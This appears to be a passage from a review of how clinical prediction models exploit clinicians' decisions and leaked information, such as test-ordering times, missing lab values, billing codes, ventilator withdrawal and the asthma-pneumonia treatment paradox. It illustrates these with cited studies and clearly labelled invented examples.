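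Having had a test, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive. Those 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. The result or timing of the test improved the prediction of survival for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of them (68%).

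The effect can be large for white blood cell counts. Of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive at follow-up, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high one. Survival differed even more with the time between tests. It was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but at least 95% for those with an abnormal count after a year or more. Doctors rarely repeat the test within a day unless they think the patient is sick.

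The hour partly reflects where the patient was, since most people who have blood taken at four in the morning are in a hospital bed. Accounting for this explained only some of the association. The meaning of an early-morning test therefore depends on which patients are in the data. If a model learned from all the patients of the two Boston hospitals that an early test is a bad sign, it would be wrong about the intensive care patients whom Boag and colleagues studied, whose early-morning counts were mostly normal.

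Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models crude, so the 68% does not mean that a full model would depend more on timing than on results. They also point out that some laboratory values rise and fall over the day, so the hour of a test can hold biological information too. For 127 of the 210 tests with two usable consecutive measurements, results and timing together predicted better than either alone.

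### Orders and results in the same patients

A 2026 preprint made a fairer comparison by using the same patients for both kinds of data. Its researchers took 305,732 admissions from MIMIC-IV and trained one model on laboratory and vital-sign values, one on test-ordering patterns and one on both. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small flowcharts. These are the AUROCs on about 45,000 held-out admissions:

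| Outcome | Values | Ordering patterns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.705 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.882 | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| Sepsis | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.926 |

The ordering patterns predicted death just as well among patients with no recorded chronic disease (0.912), so the orders were not just a sign of long-standing illness. The measured values predicted every outcome better than the orders did, though only very slightly better for readmission.

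The orders and the values also overlap heavily. Adding the orders to a model that already had the values improved its prediction of death by only 0.002, as one would expect if doctors order tests largely because of things the values also reflect.

### What a missing test means

The absence of a test provides the same information about the patient, which researchers call *informative missingness*. Ghassemi and colleagues use lactate tests to illustrate three kinds of missing data. If a power cut wipes out some of the results, the gaps have nothing to do with the patients, and the values are *missing completely at random*. If nurses test trauma patients less often but the record shows who had trauma, a model can take this into account, and the values are, confusingly, called *missing at random*. If staff skip the test because a patient looks well to them in a way that nobody writes down, the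 values are *missing not at random*, and a model that ignores the reason can make harmful predictions.

*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) reports figures on lactate tests that show how much ordering a test can reveal. The researchers studied emergency patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, 574 with sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and 590 without it.

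| First lactate test | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Within one hour | 71% | 30% |
| After one to three hours | 20% | 13% |
| Later | 8% | 6% |
| Never | 1% | 51% |

Ranking these patients only by how soon staff sent the lactate test, without using the result, gives an AUROC of about 0.78. A model that Prasad and colleagues built from nine basic facts, such as age, temperature and breathing rate, also reached 0.78 on the same patients. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the lactate order, because the study's definition of sepsis counts a raised lactate as one sign of organ failure, so patients without the test had one fewer way to meet it.

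Ordering patterns can also change within a few years. In a later, smaller group from the same hospital, only 39% of patients with sepsis and 5% of the others had a lactate test within an hour. An alarm triggered by every test in the first hour would therefore have caught 39% of the sepsis cases in this group, compared with 71% in the earlier one. Staff may have started ordering the test later, or the two groups may have differed in other ways. In either case, a model that had learned the earlier pattern would have been out of date.

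More testing causes the opposite error. Ghassemi and colleagues warn that a model can predict too many heart attacks if it was trained at a hospital where doctors measured troponin only in probable cases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tested patients had a heart attack, and the hospital then tests another 4,000 low-risk patients, of whom 10 have one. The risk among tested patients drops from 20% to 4.2%. A model that assigns every tested patient a 20% risk will predict 1,000 heart attacks instead of 210.

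#### When nobody suspects anything

If developers fill in missing test results with a typical value, an untested patient looks the same as one with a normal result. Prasad and colleagues describe how this could lead to an "awareness deadlock". A doctor fails to suspect sepsis and orders no tests. Because the model receives no abnormal results, it gives a low risk, which reassures the doctor, who then delays testing longer than they would have without the model.

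Prasad and colleagues present the deadlock as a theoretical risk and do not report any patients harmed by it. But the conditions for it are common. Their paper cites a review of 107 prediction algorithms, none of which allowed for the possibility that the presence of a test was informative. Ghassemi and colleagues note that values can also be missing because some groups of patients get less care. A model that treats a missing test as reassuring could then underestimate these patients' risk.

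Leaving out every patient with missing data creates a different problem, because the patients who remain are sicker than average, as Rusanov and colleagues warned. *COMBIO* (2026), a search for simple risk formulas based on routine blood tests, first compared its formula with existing ones on MIMIC-IV admissions that had all the necessary results. The death rate was 6.5% in this group, compared with 2.4% across all admissions.

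#### The length of nurses' notes

Missing text can also be informative. In *ISeeU2*, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020) trained a neural network to predict death from the first 48 hours of nursing notes for 16,970 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. It reached an AUROC of 0.863. Nurses wrote more about patients who died (a median of 1,135 words) than about survivors (934 words).

The network needed inputs of equal length, so Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez cut longer texts to 500 words and filled shorter ones with meaningless padding characters. They then estimated how much each word and padding character had moved the prediction, using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one input over many combinations of the others. Most padding characters moved the prediction toward survival. The network had learned that patients the nurses wrote little about would probably live.

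The amount of padding can't have mattered for most patients, though. Three quarters of them had at least 724 words of notes, and after the 500-word cut the network could not distinguish a 600-word text from a 6,000-word one by length. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez did not measure how much of the AUROC came from padding. They regard the finding as a strength of neural networks, which can use information that older severity scores ignore. But if a hospital introduced shorter note templates, the same patients could appear safer.

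### Arguments for and against these features

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the traces of clinicians' decisions as noise. A test order at four in the morning reflects a doctor's experience, an examination of the patient and an impression of the main complaint, and records rarely contain these in any other coded form. Clinical judgement is good evidence of how ill someone is, and sometimes the only evidence available. Researchers working with insurance claims have no test results, but they can use a short gap between two tests as a sign that the first was abnormal.

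Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues see a use for such models in planning. A hospital manager deciding how many nurses to bring in needs to know how ill the current patients are, and that information is useful even if the doctors already have it. The researchers also propose comparing a model of doctors' actions with a model that reads scans. If the doctors' orders after a lung scan suggest a low risk but the scan model gives a high one, either the doctors have missed something or the scan model is wrong, and someone should take another look. This comparison requires the first model to reproduce the clinicians' opinion, so its dependence on their decisions is an advantage.

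The same dependence is a drawback at the bedside. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that relies on the order will still predict a high risk. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues worry that the doctor may then depart from normal practice to find out why. Any extra tests could raise the predicted risk further, and would make the new records differ from those the model learned from.

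A model can score highly even when its predictions give staff no new information. In *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Smith quotes Donna Tjandra, who helped evaluate the Epic Sepsis Model, as saying that data recorded after a clinician suspects sepsis can make performance "appear strong" without helping anyone.

As with the chaplain's visit, there is therefore a strong case for keeping these features when a manager or researcher will use the prediction, but little reason to keep them when it goes to the team that made the decisions.

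### What happens when developers remove them

Removing the orders can leave a model's performance almost unchanged. In the 2026 preprint, a model that kept the laboratory and vital-sign values scored only 0.002 lower without the orders in predicting both death and sepsis.

The combined model nevertheless relied on the orders when it had them. Among patients with abnormal values whose doctors had ordered many tests, the ordering features accounted for 41% of the total contribution to the sepsis predictions, as measured by Shapley values. Laboratory and vital-sign values accounted for 30%, and baseline characteristics for the rest. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model hardly used a feature just because the score barely drops without it, since other features can make up for its absence.

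Deleting a single order achieves little because a worried doctor usually orders several things at once, and the model can use any of the others instead. Acute kidney injury is defined by a blood test for creatinine, yet in the preprint, removing all information about creatinine orders lowered the ordering model's AUROC for kidney injury only from 0.835 to 0.833. Removing the entries for antibiotics and other antimicrobial drugs lowered its AUROC for sepsis from 0.913 to 0.897.

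Test results can also stand in for orders, because a result exists only if someone requested the test. Decision trees like those in the preprint can treat a missing value as its own category, so deleting the list of orders but keeping the results may not remove the doctor's suspicion from the data. The preprint's model of laboratory and vital-sign values included some clinicians' decisions too. Its AUROC for sepsis fell by 0.008 when the researchers removed the antimicrobial entries, which implies that the model had been using them.

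Accuracy also depends on these features more in some hospitals than in others. Another 2026 study tested whether sepsis models mainly learn how intensively staff are caring for a patient. Its researchers registered their thresholds before seeing any data. Their main analysis, of 65,241 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, did not support the hypothesis. Removing the features that reflected the intensity of care lowered the AUROC by only 0.003. Using only these features, a simple model reached 0.66 and a more flexible one 0.73, well below the 0.912 that ordering patterns reached for sepsis in the preprint. One likely reason is that the preprint covered the whole hospital, while everyone in intensive care is tested frequently, so testing does less to distinguish the sickest patients.

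In an exploratory analysis of 208 American hospitals, the same researchers found a drop of 0.076, many times larger than at Beth Israel. Much research relies on MIMIC, which comes from one academic hospital, so developers elsewhere can't assume their models would lose as little.

The surest way to keep a doctor's suspicion out of a model is to use only information collected from nearly every patient. Prasad and colleagues did this for sepsis with the nine basic facts that staff collect on arrival. The model scored 0.77 on held-out patients and between 0.74 and 0.79 at four hospitals in a later period. A second version added whether the patient had a major chronic illness and the answers to three yes-or-no questions. It scored 0.83 on the held-out patients and between 0.78 and 0.83 at the four hospitals. Reviewers answered the questions afterwards from the first notes on each patient, so it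 is unclear whether staff in a crowded emergency department would take the time to answer them.

*COMBIO* took a similar approach to predicting death. It repeated its search with ten blood measurements that at least 90% of admissions had, and found a formula that combines four of them: urea nitrogen, white blood cells, variation in the size of red blood cells, and platelets. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.786 on 119,435 held-out admissions, much lower than the 0.905 that the preprint obtained from ordering patterns in the same database, partly because a formula with four values is much simpler. However, its predictions hardly depend on whether a doctor was already worried.

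## Information recorded after the prediction should have been made

Developers have also trained models on information that, unlike a doctor's order, nobody could have had when the prediction was needed. When such information reveals the outcome, the problem is called *label leakage*. A leaking model can do very well in testing because the test patients' records are as complete as the training patients'. But its best features are missing when a hospital uses it on patients who are still in the hospital.

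### A timeline of one admission

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors later diagnose appendicitis, and the patient develops septic shock (a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection), has a cardiac arrest several days later and dies. The table below adds a ventilator and invented times to this example. The patient arrives at 08:00 on Monday, and at 08:00 on Tuesday a model is supposed to estimate the patient's risk of death.

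| Fact | When it happened | When staff recorded it | When the model could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Before arrival | Monday 08:20 | Monday 08:20 |
| High white blood cell count | Monday 09:00 | Monday 10:10 | Monday 10:30 |
| Drop in blood pressure | Tuesday 05:30 | Tuesday 07:50 | Tuesday 08:15 |
| Appendicitis | Before arrival | Tuesday 11:00 | Tuesday 11:20 |
| Septic shock | Wednesday 02:00 | Wednesday 02:40 | Wednesday 03:00 |
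| Cardiac arrest | Friday 04:00 | Friday 05:15 | Friday 05:30 |
| Ventilator switched off | Saturday 15:00 | Saturday 15:10 | Saturday 15:15 |
| Death | Saturday 15:40 | Saturday 15:50 | Saturday 16:00 |
| Billing codes for the diagnoses | After discharge or death | The following week | The following week |

When the prediction is made, the model has access to only the abdominal pain and the white blood cell count. The patient's blood pressure has already dropped and a nurse has typed in the reading, but the system has not released it yet. The appendix was inflamed before the patient arrived, but nobody knows. A researcher who selects data by when things happened would include both facts by mistake.

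Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, call this a *temporal leak*, meaning that the training data list a fact as available before it was in the system. They accept that some small leaks do little harm. A blood pressure reading that appears 15 minutes early is probably one of these. The billing codes are a more harmful leak, because a model making a prediction on Tuesday would have the code for a cardiac arrest that did not happen until Friday.

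### The ventilator rule

Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a mortality model trained on all the data up to the time of death may learn to predict death whenever someone has switched off the ventilator in the past hour. Patients and families often decide to withdraw treatment at the end of a terminal illness, so this rule would score well on nearly any measure. It would have no clinical use, because the people who switched off the ventilator already expected the patient to die.

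This developer used the outcome to decide where each record ends. Nobody at the bedside knows that a patient is in the last hour of life, so a real prediction has to be made at a time that does not depend on the death. If the model makes its only prediction at 08:00 on Tuesday, its input cannot include the withdrawal of treatment on Saturday.

But if the hospital runs the model every 15 minutes, the 15:15 run on Saturday can use the record that the ventilator is off and correctly predict a death 25 minutes later. That prediction uses only information available at the time, yet it is as useless as one based on a late chaplain visit.

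### Predicting death from billing codes

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well a model can predict death in hospital from diagnostic codes. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, and 8,417 of those admissions (2.0%) ended in death. Coders had finalised the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes after discharge. The researchers left out vital signs, laboratory values and drugs so that any success would come from the codes.

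Ramadan and colleagues trained three common kinds of model and tested them on patients who had no admissions in the training data. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each code, reached an AUROC of 0.976. XGBoost and random forest, which both combine many decision trees, reached 0.973 and 0.971. The researchers report that these scores are higher than those of published models that used the same database and many more kinds of information.

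The weights in the logistic regression show how it did this. An odds ratio is the factor by which a code multiplies the odds of death when the other codes stay the same.

| Code | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding under the skull's lining, with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Palliative-care encounter | 98 | 83 to 116 |
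| Temporary loss of vision | 96 | 46 to 203 |
| Acute sinusitis | 37 | 12 to 112 |

If a patient's other codes imply a 2% risk of death, which is odds of 0.0204, a code for cardiac arrest multiplies those odds by 220 and raises the risk to about 82%. The code for brain death raises it to only 70%, although American law treats brain death as death. The wide interval for brain death suggests that few patients had this code, and those who did probably had other codes, such as coma, that already accounted for much of their risk.

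The decision-tree models relied heavily on similar entries. The code for a do-not-resuscitate order was the most important feature for XGBoost and the second most important for the random forest, after palliative care. These codes record decisions that staff and families had made by the end of the stay, but not when they made them.

The code for a superficial injury to the cornea, the clear front of the eye, was the 17th most important feature for XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may have been a sign of low risk. This is a guess, because their measure shows how much a feature helped the model, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Heavily sedated patients can injure a cornea when their eyes do not close fully, so the code could instead have been a sign of severe illness.

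#### How common the practice is

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies, 50 using MIMIC-III and 50 using MIMIC-IV, starting with those that had the most citations per year. Of the 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of those 92 (40.2%) used that admission's ICD codes as input, despite warnings against this in the documentation of both databases.

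The review shows that the practice is common, but the researchers did not retrain the 37 models without the codes, so it does not show how much the practice inflated each model's score. Some of those models may have used the codes mainly for long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which staff usually know about on admission. Ramadan and colleagues state that their findings apply only to research on MIMIC. They suspect leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which often have poorer documentation, but they have no evidence for this. Coding practices may also differ between MIMIC and other hospitals' data.

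A single leaking feature can substantially inflate a model's measured performance. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) describes a model that predicted which patients with COVID-19 would need intensive care. Removing mechanical ventilation from the inputs lowered the model's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the share of its alarms that were correct from 49% to 17%. Patients usually go on a ventilator after they enter intensive care, so the feature mostly identified patients who were already there.

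#### Why present-on-admission flags do not solve the problem

American hospitals attach a flag to each diagnostic code to show whether the patient had the condition on admission. Keeping only the codes flagged "yes" would remove the cardiac arrest from the example, but the model would still be using information recorded too late. Ramadan and colleagues point out that, under the US Medicare agency's rules, coders assign the flag after they have assigned the code, so neither is available on Tuesday morning.

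Another problem is that the flag indicates when the patient had the disease, not when anyone knew about it. The patient in the example had appendicitis on arrival, so the code would get a "yes". A model that used that code at 08:00 on Tuesday would have the diagnosis three hours before the doctors did.

### Why a ban on future data is not enough

The common advice, which some call the "no time machine" rule, is to exclude everything recorded after the prediction time. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023), by Davis and colleagues, argues that avoiding leakage takes more nuance. It recommends that developers consider the *cadence*, *perspective* and *applicability* of predictions, and argues that leakage is sometimes appropriate.

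One way to apply these terms is to ask when a model runs, from what point in time the outcome is considered, and which patients the model is for. In the ventilator example, how often the model runs matters because a model that runs once, on the second day, will rarely encounter a withdrawal of treatment, while one that runs every 15 minutes will encounter nearly all of them.

The same feature can be acceptable in one model and not in another, depending on whether it has been recorded by the time the model is used. A researcher sorting last year's finished admissions by diagnosis can use the billing codes because they already exist. A bedside model must predict an outcome that has not happened yet, so it has to work without codes that are entered afterward.

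Applicability concerns which patients the prediction could still help. Once a family has decided to withdraw treatment, a warning of death no longer helps, so the hospital could stop making predictions for that patient.

Some leaks come from how the label was defined, regardless of when the data were recorded. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) examined two public autism screening datasets for which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. In the toddler dataset, the label was positive whenever a child scored more than 3 on a ten-item questionnaire. The earlier models had the questionnaire answers as input, so they only had to learn to add up the score. When Ben Ammar and Karamti removed the questionnaire from both datasets, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.766 using background facts such as age, sex and family history. The label was also only a screening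 result, so even perfect accuracy would not have shown that a model could diagnose autism.

### The dispute over a statewide hypertension model

A model from Maine shows how hard it can be to decide whether a feature leaks. In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) used one year of a person's health records to predict whether they would be first diagnosed with high blood pressure in the following year. The records came from an exchange covering almost 95% of the state's population. They trained the model on 823,627 people and tested it on 680,810 from the following year, leaving out anyone who already had the diagnosis in their records.

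The model reached an AUROC of 0.917 on the first group and 0.870 on the second, while earlier hypertension models scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Of the 41,329 people it placed in the highest risk category, 51% received the diagnosis within a year. Ye and colleagues reported that the model was already in use across Maine and hoped it would help doctors prevent the disease.

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues objected that five of the six most important features were common drugs for high blood pressure: lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan. The model might therefore be finding people who already had the condition but whose records did not yet contain the diagnosis. A doctor who sees the prescription can infer the condition without a model. The journal invited the original study's corresponding author to reply but got no response.

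Excluding future data would not have removed these drugs, because they were prescribed before the prediction time and the live system could presumably read the prescriptions. Taking one also does not prove that someone has high blood pressure, since doctors prescribe some of them for heart failure and kidney disease.

Still, the study's design makes the objection plausible. The dataset began in January 2013, and the first group's features came from that year, so the researchers had only one year of records in which to look for an earlier diagnosis. Someone diagnosed in 2011 who only renewed a prescription in 2013 could count as a new case in 2014. They had two years of records for the second group, and the share of supposedly new cases fell from 11.2% to 8.8%. One would expect this drop if the extra year exposed more old cases, although the second group was also younger.

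It is unclear how much of the 0.870 came from the drugs. Age must account for much of it, because 89% of the people in the lowest risk category were under 35. Among people aged 65 and over, the AUROC was only 0.744. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for a new AUROC with the leakage removed. Retraining the model without the drugs would provide one but leave treated people in the data, where other features could still identify them. For a model meant to prevent hypertension, excluding everyone already taking these drugs would be better, unless their records show another reason for the prescription.

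### Records that end at different times

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a common leak in models of sepsis. For patients who got sepsis, the developer uses the record from admission to onset. The other patients have no onset, so the developer uses their whole stay. The time since admission then helps to reveal the label, as do events that usually happen shortly before discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator.

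Suppose half of the sepsis patients have one-day records and half have three-day records, while half of the other patients have three-day records and half have six-day records. Ranking patients only by how short their record is gives an AUROC of 0.875, because among pairs of one sepsis patient and one other patient, three quarters are in the right order and the rest are ties between two three-day records. If the hospital uses the model on every patient's second day, all the records are equally long and the AUROC drops to 0.5. If the hospital used the model continuously, the model would give every new patient a high risk that falls as the stay goes on.

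Removing future data can itself leak the label. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* reports a model that used no data recorded after a complication began. When the researchers kept the later data in a control experiment, the AUROC rose above 0.98, which they took as confirmation that the data had to be excluded. But if developers shorten only the records of patients who had the complication, the length of a record can still reveal the label. Developers can avoid this by using the same prediction time for all patients, such as 24 hours after admission.

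A model can also receive the total length of a stay directly as an input. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, corrected their earlier model, which predicted death from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care. An audit had found that its inputs included the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. Longer stays were associated with death, so this input gave the model information about the outcome. The corrected version scored between 0.878 and 0.900 on patients from different periods at the Boston hospital. Uddin and colleagues also changed other parts of the model, so these scores do not show how much the leak had contributed.

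*Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) describes how the end of data collection can cause a similar problem. Suppose a model that predicts whether a disease will appear within five years is trained on ten years of records, with equal numbers from each year. Half of the records start less than five years before the data end. Patients in this half who get the disease before the data end count as positive cases, but the rest have no known outcome because their five years are not over. If the developer keeps only the records with known outcomes, all the recent ones are positive. The model can then raise its score by recognising signs of a recent date, much as the date of a recording predicted the outcome in the dataset discussed with the chaplain visit.

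Lasko and colleagues also warn about patient ID numbers. If a developer collects most of the positive cases from one source and most of the negative ones from another, and then numbers the patients in order, the ID number indicates the likely label. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues give the example of a cancer model that learns which range of ID numbers belongs to a cancer hospital.

Early signs of illness are harder to classify. Fever and a fast heartbeat may appear before the official start of sepsis but when the disease is already obvious to staff. Lasko and colleagues count these as subtle leaks that make a prediction less useful. Yet a model without these signs would miss patients whom nobody has examined properly, so moving the prediction time earlier seems better than removing fever from the model's inputs. Antibiotics are a clearer case, because a sepsis score that rises after treatment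 has started comes too late to prompt it.

### Deciding what the model may read

Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing the prediction time in advance and then using storage time (the store time in MIMIC) to decide which data to include, because documentation lags behind events. They also advise developers to ask clinicians and the hospital's data specialists what each time stamp means, and to draw patient timelines by storage time to imitate live use.

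They further suggest that every article include a brief statement of where each class of variable came from and when it was available. For the Tuesday-morning model, such a statement might contain these rules:

| Variable | Source | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Bedside chart | Stored before 08:00 on Tuesday |
| Laboratory results | Laboratory system | Result stored by then, whenever staff took the sample |
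| Drugs given | Barcode scans | Scan stored by then |
| Diagnostic codes | Billing system | Finalised codes from earlier admissions only |

Even codes from earlier admissions need checking, because hospitals may edit them during disputes with insurers. A dated list of the patient's problems kept by the doctors would be a better source of diagnoses, but MIMIC does not include one.

Some recent studies follow similar rules. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) used discharge summaries to predict death within 90 days. It set the prediction time to the latest of the patient's discharge, the summary's chart time and the summary's storage time, so that the summary was already available. *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that search hospital records themselves, and always hid the current stay's diagnosis and procedure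 codes.

When developers don't know exactly when information became available, they can assume a late time. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* withheld results from the current hour and the hour before, in case the laboratory had not returned them yet. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, reconstructed hospital stays from written notes and released any event with uncertain timing on the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information from the model instead of leaking it. These precautions may make a model look slightly worse in testing than it would be in use.

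#### When stored data do not reach the model

Storage time shows when a fact entered the hospital's records, but a model may read from a different system that receives it later. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) reports that the University of Michigan's research database could not supply data on drugs and laboratory values for current stays in near real time. The team built new tables that provided data, including drug records and vital signs, with a delay of less than eight hours. If the delay was close to eight hours, a reading stored at 01:00 might not reach a model that ran at 08:00.

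Other teams found such gaps when they prepared their models for live use or tested them on live data. *Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* describes an emergency department model that originally used diagnosis codes from the current visit. Professional coders added some of these codes several days later, so the developers removed them from the model before launch. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, from a British hospital trust, compared a full model with a simpler one. The full model's performance dropped more than the simpler model's on live data, partly because information from patients' assessments before surgery was less complete in the live data than in the historical records.

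*DEPLOYR* reports that 12 models for predicting laboratory results generally had AUROCs several percentage points lower in live tests than on past records. Its researchers suspect that some data were visible in the research database but not in the live system, though changes in the patients or mismatches between the two data sources could also explain the drop.

#### Information that arrives in time but still reveals the decision

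According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, an input available before the prediction time obeys the timing rule, but whether it is suitable also depends on how the information arose. For example, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) warns that doctors' notes can mention plans for discharge before the patient formally leaves. Excluding the discharge summary and everything with a later time stamp would not remove those plans.

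Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule when they tested whether AI systems could make safe decisions during a hospital stay. They withheld clinicians' assessments, plans, diagnoses and discharge orders at every stage, even after staff had written them down. The systems received test results as they became available, but only for tests the doctors had chosen to perform.

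## Treatment that makes dangerous conditions look safe

Even if a developer removes every order, note and plan from a model's inputs, clinicians' decisions still affect the label, because treatment changes who dies. If doctors treat a dangerous condition early and intensively, many of the patients survive and the condition looks safe in the records, which is called the *treatment paradox*. A model trained on such records predicts a low risk for patients with the condition, and a hospital that responds by giving them less care withholds the treatment that kept the risk low. The best-known example is a rule from a 1990s research project that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

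### The pneumonia project

In the 1990s, a team at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, where treatment was cheaper and more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network and a system that learns if-then rules. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. The models received 46 facts about each patient, such as age, other diseases, blood results and X-ray findings.

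Each model picked the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the researchers counted how many of them had died. When the models picked about 30% of the test patients, fewer than 1.5% of those picked had died. The researchers varied the share picked from 10% to 60%, and the models' error rates always stayed within one percentage point of each other.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the two programs behind the rule system. The first generated many rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". The second chose among them, counting a death in the low-risk group as many times worse than a needless high-risk label. When it counted a death as 30 times worse, the chosen rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them (1%) had died.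 The project's clinicians considered that rate acceptable.

Both papers list asthma as an input, but neither mentions the famous rule about it. The account comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the original project. On one of the project's datasets, the rule system learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. Because people could read the rules, they noticed that this one contradicted medical knowledge. But the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues say the treatment worked so well that these patients' death rate fell below average.

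The project hoped to run a clinical trial, and the neural networks were its most accurate models. The team reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. It could fix that in several ways, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but it could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it.

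### How the papers differ from the popular story

The team found the pattern in the rule system and only inferred that the neural network shared it, though people often say the network learned to send asthma patients home. The team never used the network on patients. The rules and the logistic regression both contained the error, even though people could read them.

The loss of accuracy from giving up the network was probably smaller than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports matching figures, but for a different group of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. Besides death, the outcome in that study included severe complications and admission to intensive care for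 respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock.

In that comparison, the rule system scored 0.851 and the best network 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression did unusually badly. It scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but only 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers had selected its variables. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

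The explanation for the asthma pattern is also less certain than it sounds. None of these papers reports how many asthma patients went to intensive care or compares death rates at each level of care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and the North Carolina Medical Journal also emphasises early care. Doctors may also have admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia as a precaution, which would lower the death rate for asthma patients in a database of hospital patients even if intensive care did nothing. If asthma patients were less ill when they arrived, sending them home would be less dangerous than the usual explanation implies.

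### The risk in the records and the risk without treatment

A model trained on past patients estimates P(death | asthma), the probability of death for a patient with asthma under the care that such patients received. This is an average over the different levels of care:

P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, no intensive care) × P(no intensive care | asthma)

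A doctor deciding whether a patient needs intensive care has to know P(death | asthma, no intensive care), which can be much higher than the average. The following numbers are invented to show how this can happen:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 65 of 1,000 died (6.5%) |
| No asthma | 40 of 1,000 died (4%) | 1,080 of 9,000 died (12%) | 1,120 of 10,000 died (11.2%) |

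Asthma patients have a higher risk of death than other patients, both in intensive care and on the ward. But when all patients are combined, asthma appears to lower the risk from 11.2% to 6.5%, because 90% of the asthma patients received intensive care, compared with 10% of the others. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and Ghassemi and colleagues use the asthma case to illustrate it.

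If the hospital put all 1,000 asthma patients on the ward because of the 6.5% figure, about 200 would die instead of 65, assuming that the 100 already treated there were typical. A held-out test would not reveal the danger, because 6.5% is also the correct death rate for the patients in the test. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) similarly warns that the predictive performance of disease-progression models can stay stable even when their answers to what-if questions are unstable.

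Cooper and colleagues knew about this problem. Their 1997 paper states the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this because everyone in their database was in hospital. The assumption could easily fail for asthma. The inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, but doctors would need the prediction before deciding whether to admit the patient.

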